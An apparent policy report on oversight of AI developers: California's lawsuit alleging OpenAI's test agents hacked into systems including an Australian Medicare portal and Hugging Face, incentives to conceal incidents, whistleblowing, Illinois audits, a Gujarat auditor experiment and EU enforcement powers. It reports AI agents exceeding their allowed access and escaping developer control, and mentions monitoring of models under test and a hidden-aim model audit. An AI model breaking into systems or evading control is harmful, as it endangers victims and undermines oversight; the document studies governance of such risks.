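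He has a point about the rest of the industry, since Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. Some details in the complaint are also open to challenge. California writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it, but OpenAI's technical report describes an internal alert that led its staff to the evidence. That correction would not help OpenAI's defence much, because earlier alerts had produced no result.

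Bonta wants the court to order safer testing and to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. Other ways of counting violations could produce a far larger sum, but the testing orders would probably matter more to OpenAI.

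No court has yet ruled on the allegations in the case. In a 22 November newsletter, Bonta announced only that he had filed the lawsuit. Reuters covered the newsletter in *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

### When reporting pays

A developer deciding whether to report an incident has to weigh the certain cost of reporting against the risk of being caught. Call the cost of reporting C. It includes lost customers, legal fees and the time of the people who deal with regulators. If the developer conceals the incident, outsiders discover it with probability p, and the developer then bears the same cost C plus a penalty F for having hidden it. Concealment costs p × (C + F) on average, so reporting is at least as cheap when

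p ≥ C / (C + F)

These figures are invented, except for the smaller penalty, which matches California's maximum for one violation. Suppose C is $50 million. If F is $1 million, p must reach 50/51, or 98 per cent, before reporting pays, so a developer that cared only about money would report only if it was almost certain to be found out. If F is $200 million, the threshold falls to 50/250, or 20 per cent.

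The penalty in this model need not be a legal one. Customers and politicians usually resent a cover-up more than the original accident. If this extra resentment cost the developer $49 million, that loss and a $1 million fine would together lower the threshold to 50 per cent. A European fine alone could lower it further. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, a fine of 3 per cent is $600 million, which would make the threshold about 8 per cent.

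The model makes OpenAI's email to Services Australia look surprising, because Kwon agreed that the breach might otherwise have stayed hidden. One explanation is that OpenAI was deciding about many incidents, since it has informed more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. If each of 100 incidents had an independent 5 per cent chance of coming out, the chance that at least one would come out was over 99 per cent, and investigators would then have asked about the rest. The Hugging Face attack had also prompted outsiders to look for incidents. Reuters reports that AI companies have disclosed some incidents only after independent researchers discovered them. Some people at OpenAI presumably also thought that Australia ought to know, and people can resist the financial pressure that the model describes.

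### The advantage of not looking

This section has so far assumed that the developer knows an incident has happened. Under all three sets of rules, the time limit for reporting starts when the developer knows about the incident, and a company has some control over what it knows.

In another invented case, a developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its old logs contain one incident of the kind described above. A thorough search would cost $10 million and would certainly find any such incident. If the developer searches and reports what it finds, it pays $10 million for the search and, half the time, $50 million for the report, an average of $35 million. If it doesn't search, outsiders have a 10 per cent chance of finding the incident, if there is one. If they find it, the developer pays $50 million but no penalty for concealment, because it didn't know about the incident. The average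 cost of not searching is 0.5 × 0.1 × $50 million, or $2.5 million.

The developer therefore saves $32.5 million by remaining ignorant. The penalty F is not part of this calculation, so a legislature could raise it from $1 million to $1 billion without giving the developer any more reason to search.

Real developers do have reasons to search. A company that sells agents wants to know when they disobey, and finding a fault early may prevent an expensive accident. OpenAI said in the autumn that it was spending more than $500,000 a day on having its models review about 50 petabytes of data for misbehaviour. But it started that review after an attack had made the subject unavoidable. The lawsuit also gives other developers a reason not to search, because California's figure of 80 came from OpenAI's own count, and a company that had never counted would have had no figure to provide.

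It is also unclear whose knowledge would start the reporting period. OpenAI's on-call staff saw the alert of 27 June but did not understand what it meant. SB 53 does not define discovery, so a lawyer could argue either that the company knew when those engineers saw the alert or that it knew only when a manager understood it. The second reading favours companies whose staff are slow to pass on warnings, because their reporting period would start later.

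### A duty to monitor

A record-keeping law could also require developers to search their agents' records within a set time and keep the results for inspectors. If OpenAI had been required to search each test run within 14 days, it should have found the Medicare break-in by about 2 July. The deadline for reporting could then be counted from the date by which a proper search would have found the incident, whether or not the company carried one out.

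The penalty for failing to search has to be large enough to cancel what a developer saves by not searching. In the invented case, that saving is $32.5 million, so if inspectors caught half of the developers that failed to search, the fine would have to be at least $65 million.

Existing laws contain the beginnings of such a duty. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they identify critical safety incidents and manage the risks of internal use, and a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined. But the developer writes the framework, so it can promise a weekly search for incidents or only vague vigilance. California also requires developers to regularly summarize any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the developer chooses what to assess. Under the European Code, signatories are asked to look for incidents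 in sources such as media and police reports and to make it easy for users to report them. Those methods suit public models much better than internal ones.

Banks offer a precedent, since American law requires them to monitor transactions for signs of money laundering as well as report what they find. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty and agreed to pay about $3 billion after prosecutors found that it had left 92 per cent of its transaction volume unmonitored for more than six years. The case shows that a government can punish a failure to monitor with a penalty large enough to matter to a large company, but also that such a failure can continue for years despite the law.

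Inspectors of AI developers would also have to judge whether the monitoring works. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), evaluators such as METR have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. A company could run an AI monitor over every log, file the results on time and still miss most incidents.

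Inspectors could test this by planting incidents, as the drug-company inspectors Braithwaite studied did with understrength samples. They might add 50 faked break-ins to a developer's logs and count how many its staff reported. If the staff reported 45, inspectors could place some trust in the company's reporting, at least for incidents resembling the fakes. If they reported only ten, the company would have to explain why. The developer would still have to let the inspectors into its systems and help them make convincing fakes, but it would no longer be the only one judging how well it catches incidents.

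### Protecting employees who report

Whistleblower protection raises p, the chance that a concealed incident comes out. Suppose ten employees know about an incident and each decides independently whether to tell an authority. With the $200 million penalty, the company does better to report once p reaches 20 per cent, which happens if each employee has only about a 2 per cent chance of speaking. With the $1 million penalty, p must reach 98 per cent, and each employee would need a 32 per cent chance. Few companies have staff that willing to speak, so whistleblower protection does much more good when the fines are substantial.

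Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists whistleblower protection as a feature of California's SB 53 but not of New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 mainly protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a breach of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A data engineer who happened to see the Medicare logs probably would not have that kind of job or be reporting that kind of problem. California's general law on reporting illegal conduct might give the engineer some protection, but the engineer would have to work out whether an agent's intrusion into an Australian server was illegal, and who had broken the law. Employees need a simpler rule, because reporting may put their careers at risk.

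State officials evidently doubt that the current rules are enough. California accuses OpenAI of discouraging its employees from speaking up about safety. A group of state attorneys general has also called on the company to protect employees from retaliation when they report unlawful or harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

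Paying whistleblowers could also help. Under American securities law, whistleblowers receive between 10 and 30 per cent of what the government collects in cases worth more than $1 million. At those rates, a $1 million fine would yield at most $300,000, which is poor compensation for someone who might lose a job and a large shareholding in an AI company.

Whistleblowers would not have shortened the first 54 days of the Medicare delay, because apparently nobody knew there was anything to report. They could still report a decision not to look for incidents. If a manager cancels a search of old logs for fear of what it might find, an inspector would want to know, and the law should protect an engineer who overhears the decision and reports it, even though no incident has come to light.

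### Confidential reports and limited immunity

Fines and whistleblowers make concealing incidents riskier, and American aviation has also made reporting them easier. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood their clearance to descend, killing all 92 people on board. A crew from another airline had nearly made the same mistake at the same airport about six weeks earlier. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at other airlines.

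Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send NASA confidential accounts of mistakes and hazards, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. NASA runs the system rather than the FAA because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. This immunity does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and it is not available to pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

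In the invented example, suppose that confidentiality and immunity cut the cost of reporting from $50 million to $5 million. A developer caught concealing an incident would still pay $51 million, including the $1 million fine. Reporting would then be the less expensive choice once p reached 5/51, or about 10 per cent. Cutting the cost of reporting therefore lowers the threshold more than the $200 million penalty did. It does less to encourage developers to search for incidents. Searching and reporting would cost $12.5 million on average, against $2.5 million for not searching, so the developer would still prefer not to search unless the law also required it.

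California and New York already offer confidentiality, but not immunity. Under New York's RAISE Act, the office that receives reports must consider passing them to the state's attorney general, who can sue. Bonta used a number that OpenAI had given him as an accusation in his lawsuit, and a company lawyer who has read the complaint may advise the next client to volunteer less information.

NASA's aviation reporting system is an imperfect model for AI developers because it mostly protects individuals who report their own errors, whereas a developer is a company with lawyers, shareholders and perhaps dozens of incidents. A closer match is the FAA programme that usually spares an airline a civil penalty if the airline discloses a violation before the agency learns of it, stops it and carries out an agreed fix. The immunity should shrink as a developer's incidents recur, because a developer that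 got the same leniency for its eightieth incident as for its first would have little reason to fix the cause.

Reports would also be harder to keep anonymous. With many airlines and thousands of airliners, a report about a misread instruction could have come from almost anyone. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a description of the model and its test environment might identify the company to any specialist who read it. Removing enough detail to hide the company could make the report too vague to learn from.

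In aviation, others can also detect a pilot's mistake. Controllers follow aircraft on radar, recorders store flight data, and people at an airport can see a passenger jet land on the wrong runway. A pilot who keeps quiet about a mistake therefore runs a fair risk that someone else will report it. In the Medicare case, the victim had not noticed the breach, so the chance of discovery was probably lower. With less fear of exposure, even generous immunity would have been a weaker incentive to report.

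Finally, a near miss in the air is usually over by the time the pilot reports it, so NASA can take weeks to process the report without leaving anyone in danger. But the flaw in the Medicare portal was still there when OpenAI found the break-in, and Services Australia could fix it only after somebody told the agency. An AI version of the scheme should therefore keep reports confidential from the public for a while, but grant immunity only if the victim is warned at once, through a contact who will read the message that day.

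## Required audits in Illinois and an experiment with auditors in Gujarat

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require annual audits of AI developers. Annual audits give an auditor a reason to examine a developer's records even when nobody has reported an incident. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the requirement as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York, which also impose transparency, safety and reporting duties on large developers.

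The first Illinois audits are more than a year away, so evidence on whether required audits work has to come from other industries. Some of the best comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Four economists changed who chose and paid the auditors of several hundred factories there, then sent other people to measure the pollution again.

### What the Illinois law requires

The audit rule in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with a very capable model and few customers would be exempt. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the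 public may not see a report until 2029.

The developer chooses the auditor and can pay it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accounting has such standards, but frontier AI safety does not yet have any.

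The Act does not define "financial interest." Accenture, which has built a business on selling Claude, could probably audit Anthropic if the term means owning shares, but probably not if it means any substantial stake in the other company's success.

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything it has published under the Act. But it can require the auditor to read them on its premises, sign a confidentiality agreement, and take no notes or copies. These limits protect real secrets, but they also make it hard for an auditor to compare a document read in March with an answer given in June, or to defend an unfavourable finding when the company disputes it.

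The Act also does not mention interviews. An auditor could argue that it needs to speak to engineers, but the Act entitles it only to "materials", and the Act's main whistleblower protection does not list the auditor among the people to whom staff may safely disclose a danger. A separate amendment to the state's Whistleblower Act forbids retaliation against an employee who discloses a violation in good faith, but it does not specify to whom, so an engineer would need legal advice to know whether it covers a conversation with the auditor.

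Cooley, a law firm that works for technology companies, warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and that the findings could become evidence in lawsuits. It suggests that developers review the role of legal privilege as they prepare for an audit. Privilege lets a company keep certain communications with its lawyers confidential. This advice is ordinary, but it gives a developer a reason to run its most worrying internal reviews through its lawyers. The Act does not specify whether the auditor may read privileged documents.

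The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the law, assess the company's internal controls in detail, and explain what kind of information the auditor reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself, and can remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The Illinois law doesn't give the auditor a right to dispute the redactions in public, as METR can with Anthropic's because it negotiated that right.

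Even the state is entitled only to the redacted report. The developer must keep the full version while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so the attorney general could probably get it in a lawsuit. The legislature seems to have expected this, since it exempted unredacted reports in the state's possession from public records requests.

A developer that fails to get an audit, or breaks its own safety framework, can be fined up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. The Act contains no penalty for an auditor who does the job badly.

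### Following the framework is different from being safe

The audit tests whether the developer has "substantially complied" with one section of the Act. That section requires developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten subjects, such as how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how they manage the risks of internal use. Each developer chooses its own thresholds.

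Suppose a framework says that the company will test every new model on a set of questions about biological weapons before its staff use the model widely, and will add safeguards if the model scores above 60 per cent. A new model scores 55 per cent. The auditor can confirm that the company ran the test on time, calculated the score correctly and showed it to the right managers. But the company could pass this audit with a dangerous model if the questions left out the hardest steps in making a weapon or the 60 per cent threshold was too high. A company could also break its framework without endangering anyone, for example by testing a harmless model two weeks late.

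The staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report is a real example. METR looked at the survey questions and found the evidence inadequate, but an auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had surveyed its staff could have been satisfied.

Because developers write their own frameworks, the audit also gives them an incentive to promise less. A developer with an ambitious framework is more likely to get a bad audit than one with a vague framework, and gains nothing from the added ambition unless customers or officials read the frameworks as well as the audit reports.

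One part of the audited section forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. To check a claim that a model's risk is very low, the auditor would have to look at the evidence for it, which brings the audit closer to the question of safety. But the law excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, so a developer that made an honest mistake would probably pass.

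The rule on reporting incidents is in a different section of the Act from the one audited. The auditor has to consider how the framework deals with incidents, but could find a company substantially compliant with the audited section even if it had missed the 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident to the state. A legislature that wanted audits to catch late reports would have to add a few words to the law to widen the audit's scope.

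California has concentrated on the auditors, and its governor signed two bills about them on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state qualify and designate outside bodies to assess the safety of AI systems, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. Neither account mentions a duty to hire a designated or registered auditor. Illinois requires audits without saying who is qualified to do them, so the two states' approaches could complement each other.

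### How audits failed in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court introduced yearly pollution audits in 1996 because government inspections were not working. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system with strict written rules. Each audit team needed four people with suitable degrees and had to renew its certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, could strike off auditors who filed false reports and could cut off water and electricity to plants that filed no report.

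But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors and plant owners said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then about $200 to $300. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while the economists estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator thought the reports were useless and hardly read them, and the industry then asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did nothing with them.

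Duflo and colleagues measured how false the reports were by sending engineers to repeat the readings. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59 per cent were above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it, compared with about a fifth of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

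### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and ran through the audits of 2009 and 2010. Most of the plants made textiles. The economists assigned 233 of them at random to a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
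2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

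False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, but auditors still reported suspiciously many soot readings just under the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported more pollution at plants in the new system, where clients could not replace them and someone might repeat their measurements, than at plants that paid them directly. The improvement therefore did not come only from attracting more honest auditors or from paying auditors more in general.

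The effect on pollution itself was smaller. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings were spread.) Most of the reduction came from cleaner waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends heavily on a few very dirty plants in the old system. Capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings cuts it to 0.11, although the economists give good reasons for thinking those readings were real.

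The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. The plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters, probably because the regulator closed or disconnected plants mainly when their pollution was many times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, so it had little reason to spend money on filters.

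Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Two non-randomised comparisons give some hints. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonuses began, and auditors at plants in the old system became more accurate after the colleges unexpectedly checked one of their readings there. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of the parts would have done much alone, since an auditor whom nobody checks can take a higher fee without reporting more accurately. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries, and that over a longer period the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors.

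### Applying the Gujarat rules to AI

Illinois has banned financial ties between auditors and the developers they audit, as well as fees that depend on an audit's result. But its law on how auditors are chosen, paid and checked looks more like Gujarat's old system than the new one.

| | Old system in Gujarat | New system in Gujarat | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer |
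| Who pays | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, a flat 45,000 rupees | The developer, at a fee the two agree |
| Who repeats the auditor's work | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, for 20 per cent of readings | The law requires nobody to |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay in the second year | None |

Illinois is more lenient than the old system in two ways. It lets a developer keep the same auditor indefinitely, and it does not license auditors, so it has no licence to revoke.

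An auditor can have a strong reason to please its client even if its fee for each audit doesn't depend on the result. Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $1 million on each yearly audit of a developer, and the probability that the developer rehires it each year is 90 per cent if it is always lenient and 50 per cent if it is always strict. If the yearly probability of being rehired is r, the firm can expect r / (1 − r) further audits, which is nine if it is lenient and one if it is strict. Being strict therefore costs the firm $8 million in expected future profit.

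If an inspector also has a 20 per cent chance each year of catching a lenient auditor and barring it from the trade, the auditor's yearly chance of keeping the work falls to 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent, and it can expect about 2.6 further audits. Leniency still pays better than strictness, and the chance of being caught would have to reach 44 per cent a year to remove the advantage. But if the state assigns the auditor, and its findings don't affect whether it gets more work, leniency brings no extra work and even a small chance of being caught makes it a bad idea. These figures are invented, but they show why Duflo and colleagues think repeat checks are weak unless the state also assigns the auditor.

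Illinois could have its agency assign auditors from an approved list, perhaps California's register. Yearly rotation would be a mistake, because an AI auditor has to learn how a complicated company works before it can find anything. METR needed eleven weeks and the help of two Anthropic researchers to study one question. Duflo and colleagues accept that longer assignments may make sense where learning about a client is expensive. A three-year term would give the auditor time to learn. A developer could object to an auditor with ties to a rival, but not pick the replacement.

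The Gujarat experiment also suggests that the state should set the fee, since developers could otherwise save money by buying a cursory audit. The right fee is harder to calculate for AI. In Gujarat, the economists could use the regulator's price list to work out the cost of sampling waste water, but there is no such list for investigating whether a company's managers ignored a warning.

A second auditor could repeat some of an AI auditor's work almost exactly as the colleges did. It could count the log entries that the first auditor said were complete, run the same test on the same version of a model, or check the date on which a manager approved a release. Inspectors should choose these checks at random after the first auditor has finished, so that it cannot take care only with the parts that will be checked. The accuracy bonus could apply to the same work.

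### Where the comparison breaks down

Two competent engineers who sample the same pipe should get similar readings. In Gujarat, the colleges used the same equipment and methods as the auditors, and each pollutant had a legal limit. There is no agreed unit for the risk that an AI model will help someone make a weapon or will escape its developer's control. Two honest auditors with the same evidence could reach different conclusions, and their disagreement would not show which of them had done a bad job.

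Accuracy bonuses could then do harm. If the state paid auditors for agreeing with a second opinion, each would try to guess the other's opinion, and the safest guess would usually be the conventional view. An auditor who had noticed something new and alarming would lose money by reporting it. The state should therefore pay bonuses only for accuracy on facts that someone can check, and open the auditors' reasoning about risk to criticism by other experts.

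Planted problems are a partial substitute for a second measurement, because whoever plants them knows the right answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something at random and checks whether the person paid to watch it reports the change. Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, when it trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams found it, and the fourth, which could not see the model's weights or training data, did not. Regulators could test auditors this way before approving them, but passing would show only that an auditor can find the kinds of problems someone thought to plant. For now, the regulator would also need a developer to make the test model.

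The Gujarat engineers also needed little from the factory beyond access to the outlet, and once they were there, the factory could not do much to change the reading. (Plants did know when the auditors would visit, and could run their filters harder on those days.) But an AI auditor and anyone repeating its work would both depend on records that the developer made, stored and retrieved. If the developer left the same file out of what it gave each of them, the two audits would agree and both be wrong.

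The small number of possible auditors is another difficulty. Between 34 and 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the Gujarat experiment each year, and more of them wanted to join the new system than it could take. Only a few organisations can examine a frontier developer in depth, and some of them already work with the companies they would be auditing. If Illinois had four approved auditors and found one skimping on its audits, it would hesitate to bar that auditor, because the other three might not have the staff to replace it. The state would also have too few audits to judge an auditor by. The colleges in Gujarat could compare hundreds of readings and notice that an auditor's were usually too low, but an AI auditor with two clients might look lenient because both clients were careful.

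In a small market, each auditor's reputation may be better known and worth more. Duflo and colleagues think this could improve audits even where companies choose their own auditors. But they add that recent American history suggests reputation is not enough without oversight, and cite research on the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies.

An honest report also has to have consequences. The Gujarat regulator had cut off utilities to about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment, but plants slightly over the limit still did not improve much. For a developer with just over $500 million in revenue, the smallest that Illinois covers, a first fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. For the largest developers it is negligible. Bad publicity might hurt them more, if enough of the report is left unredacted for the public to understand what went wrong.

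### How much an audit can assure

Auditors will differ greatly in what they can see, so Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its level of assurance. They define four AI Assurance Levels. The first, at which an auditor can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system, is their starting point for frontier AI generally. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. At that level, auditors need more access to non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess the risks of the company as a whole.

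At the third level, the auditor would assume even less and examine more of the company's systems and processes. The fourth level would rule out material deception. Neither level is feasible yet, but Brundage and colleagues want leading developers to start trying out the methods that both would need.

The Illinois Act does not specify a level of audit. The auditor's right to "all materials reasonably necessary" could support an audit at the second level, especially as the auditor must assess the company's internal controls. But if the auditor could not take notes, interview engineers or search for documents independently, the audit would be closer to the first level. Readers could not tell from the words "substantially complied" which kind of audit had taken place. Illinois could fix this easily by requiring auditors to state which findings they had checked themselves and which they had accepted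 from the company.

Brundage and colleagues would also put an expiry condition on each finding. A yearly audit may be out of date within weeks, because developers change their models, the surrounding software and the safeguards. The researchers propose regular deep reviews of slow-changing areas such as company governance, extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring of the rest. Under the Illinois timetable, a developer could release several models between audits.

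Under the proposal, the auditors would be checked by a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. That board decides which firms may audit American public companies, inspects those firms' work and fines them. An AI version could run the repeat checks that Illinois lacks, but it would compete with the auditors for the same few experts and would need its own access to the developers' records. People from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the proposal, and those organizations would gain work from a larger market for audits. To their credit, the co-authors also want someone to have the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

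### Paying auditors from a common pool

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. One option is pooled funding, which Anthropic has also suggested.

Illinois's SB 315 already requires each large developer to pay the state a share of the cost of administering the Act. The legislature could add the auditors' fees to that charge. If six developers each needed a $5 million audit, the agency would collect $30 million from them, hire the auditors and pay each one regardless of what it found. The developers would still bear the cost, but none of them could threaten to switch auditors. The total is small compared with what Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest in evaluation.

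Paying auditors from a pool does little good if the developer still picks the auditor, because it could replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. If an industry association ran the pool, the largest developers could underfund it or choose its managers, and auditors would have a reason to please all of them. A state agency would be more independent, but it could set the fee too low in a bad budget year. The Gujarat fund avoided both problems, but it was a research project with a two-year budget.

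### Auditors inside the company

Even a well-paid outside auditor sees the company for only part of the year. An internal audit team is there all the time, knows where the records are and can check a month later whether a manager fixed a fault. The internal team that Schuett proposes, which would report to the board, could therefore help outside auditors too. The Illinois auditor must assess a developer's internal controls, and would have much more evidence if someone had been testing them since the previous audit.

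Senior managers can capture the internal team without giving it any improper orders. They may influence its budget and its members' promotions, and they decide which meetings it hears about. The board that is supposed to protect it may depend on the same managers for information. At an AI company, the team's members may also own shares that would fall in value if they found something serious enough to delay a release. Illinois would not let an outside auditor hold those shares.

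Some of these problems have ordinary remedies. The board could appoint the team's head, set its budget and pay its staff in cash. The outside auditor could then redo a random sample of the team's investigations, much as the Gujarat engineers did with the auditors' work. The sample should include cases that the team closed without finding anything, since a captured team would be most likely to bury a problem there. The auditor should also ask for a list of the investigations that managers stopped or refused to allow, and speak privately to the people who proposed them.

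## The European Commission's compulsory powers over AI models

Illinois relies on private auditors whom the developers choose, while the European Union has given a public authority, its executive the European Commission, the power to demand a developer's records and the model itself. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and to fine developers that refuse to cooperate. These powers should make developers less essential to their own oversight, at least where the only obstacle is that they are unwilling to help.

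The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, whose failures could cause harm across the EU. The Commission's AI Office supervises these models.

### Four articles and their limits

The European Commission's *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* pages reproduce the official text for most of these powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a legal commentary, describes Article 91.

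| Article | What the Commission can do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and seek what is necessary to show compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts, with access through a software interface or to the source code | The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, where member states sit. Either the Article 91 information was insufficient or the aim is to investigate a systemic risk |
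| 93 | Request that the developer meet its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | A request to reduce a systemic risk needs an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently and can respond before the decision. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine |

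Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls Article 91 the foundation of the system, because the AI Office cannot judge compliance without reliable information. Whether the Commission uses its other powers mostly depends on what the developer's answers show. Read literally, Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission can ask for a repair, but not before it can ask for a model's withdrawal. In practice the Commission would probably hesitate to remove a model it had not examined, since EU law requires its measures to be proportionate.

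Article 92 could give the Commission much deeper access than the text of the Act suggests. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the detailed procedure, lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, which makes it harder for the developer to learn the test questions and adjust the model to them. No evaluator is known to have negotiated terms this strong. For example, METR cannot see model architecture at Anthropic, and OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access.

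This gives the Commission access to a model, but much of what embedded evaluators want to know is in meetings, messages and people's memories. Mondaq describes powers to inspect premises and interview people only for AI systems (products built on models) that the AI Office alone supervises. The Commission might use those powers to question staff about a chatbot. Under the articles on models, its experts could see the same weights as an Anthropic engineer but would have no express right to ask that engineer why nobody acted on a warning.

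The regulation takes the choice of evaluator away from the developer. A developer can object that an expert is not independent or qualified, but the Commission decides. When judging independence, the Commission must consider the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous twelve months. METR, Apollo and Transluce all have recent agreements with OpenAI. These agreements do not automatically exclude them, but the rule could count against the evaluators with the most experience inside developers.

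In an emergency, the regulation allows the Commission to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and a breach of the Act seems likely at first sight. Articles 92, 93 and 101 of the Act do not mention interim measures, so a developer might argue in court that the Commission had no authority to create this power in a procedural regulation.

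### Models that never reach the market

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, thinks the Act can keep up and says its rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). This reading is reasonable for a model intended for European customers, because the duties to assess and reduce risk would be of little use if they began only on the day of release. It is less convincing for a model the company never intends to sell.

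The distinction matters for the Hugging Face break-in. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model, but the Commission has a firmer basis for asking about the incident because some ran on the public GPT-5.6 Sol. If only the research model had been involved, the Commission's authority could have depended on OpenAI's plans for that model, and OpenAI would have been the main source of evidence about those plans.

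A developer could also keep its most capable model for its own researchers in California and sell Europeans a weaker one. The EU could close this gap by applying the Act to all the most capable models of any company that sells models in Europe, including those the company doesn't sell. American developers, and probably their government, would object that the EU was regulating research in California.

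### What developers still do for themselves

The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how to meet these requirements. Its commitments, summarised in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), leave most of the work to the developer. A signatory writes its own safety framework, decides how much risk is acceptable, tests its models and judges whether they pass. Before releasing a model, it sends the AI Office a report on the risks it found and what it did about them. It also sends the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it.

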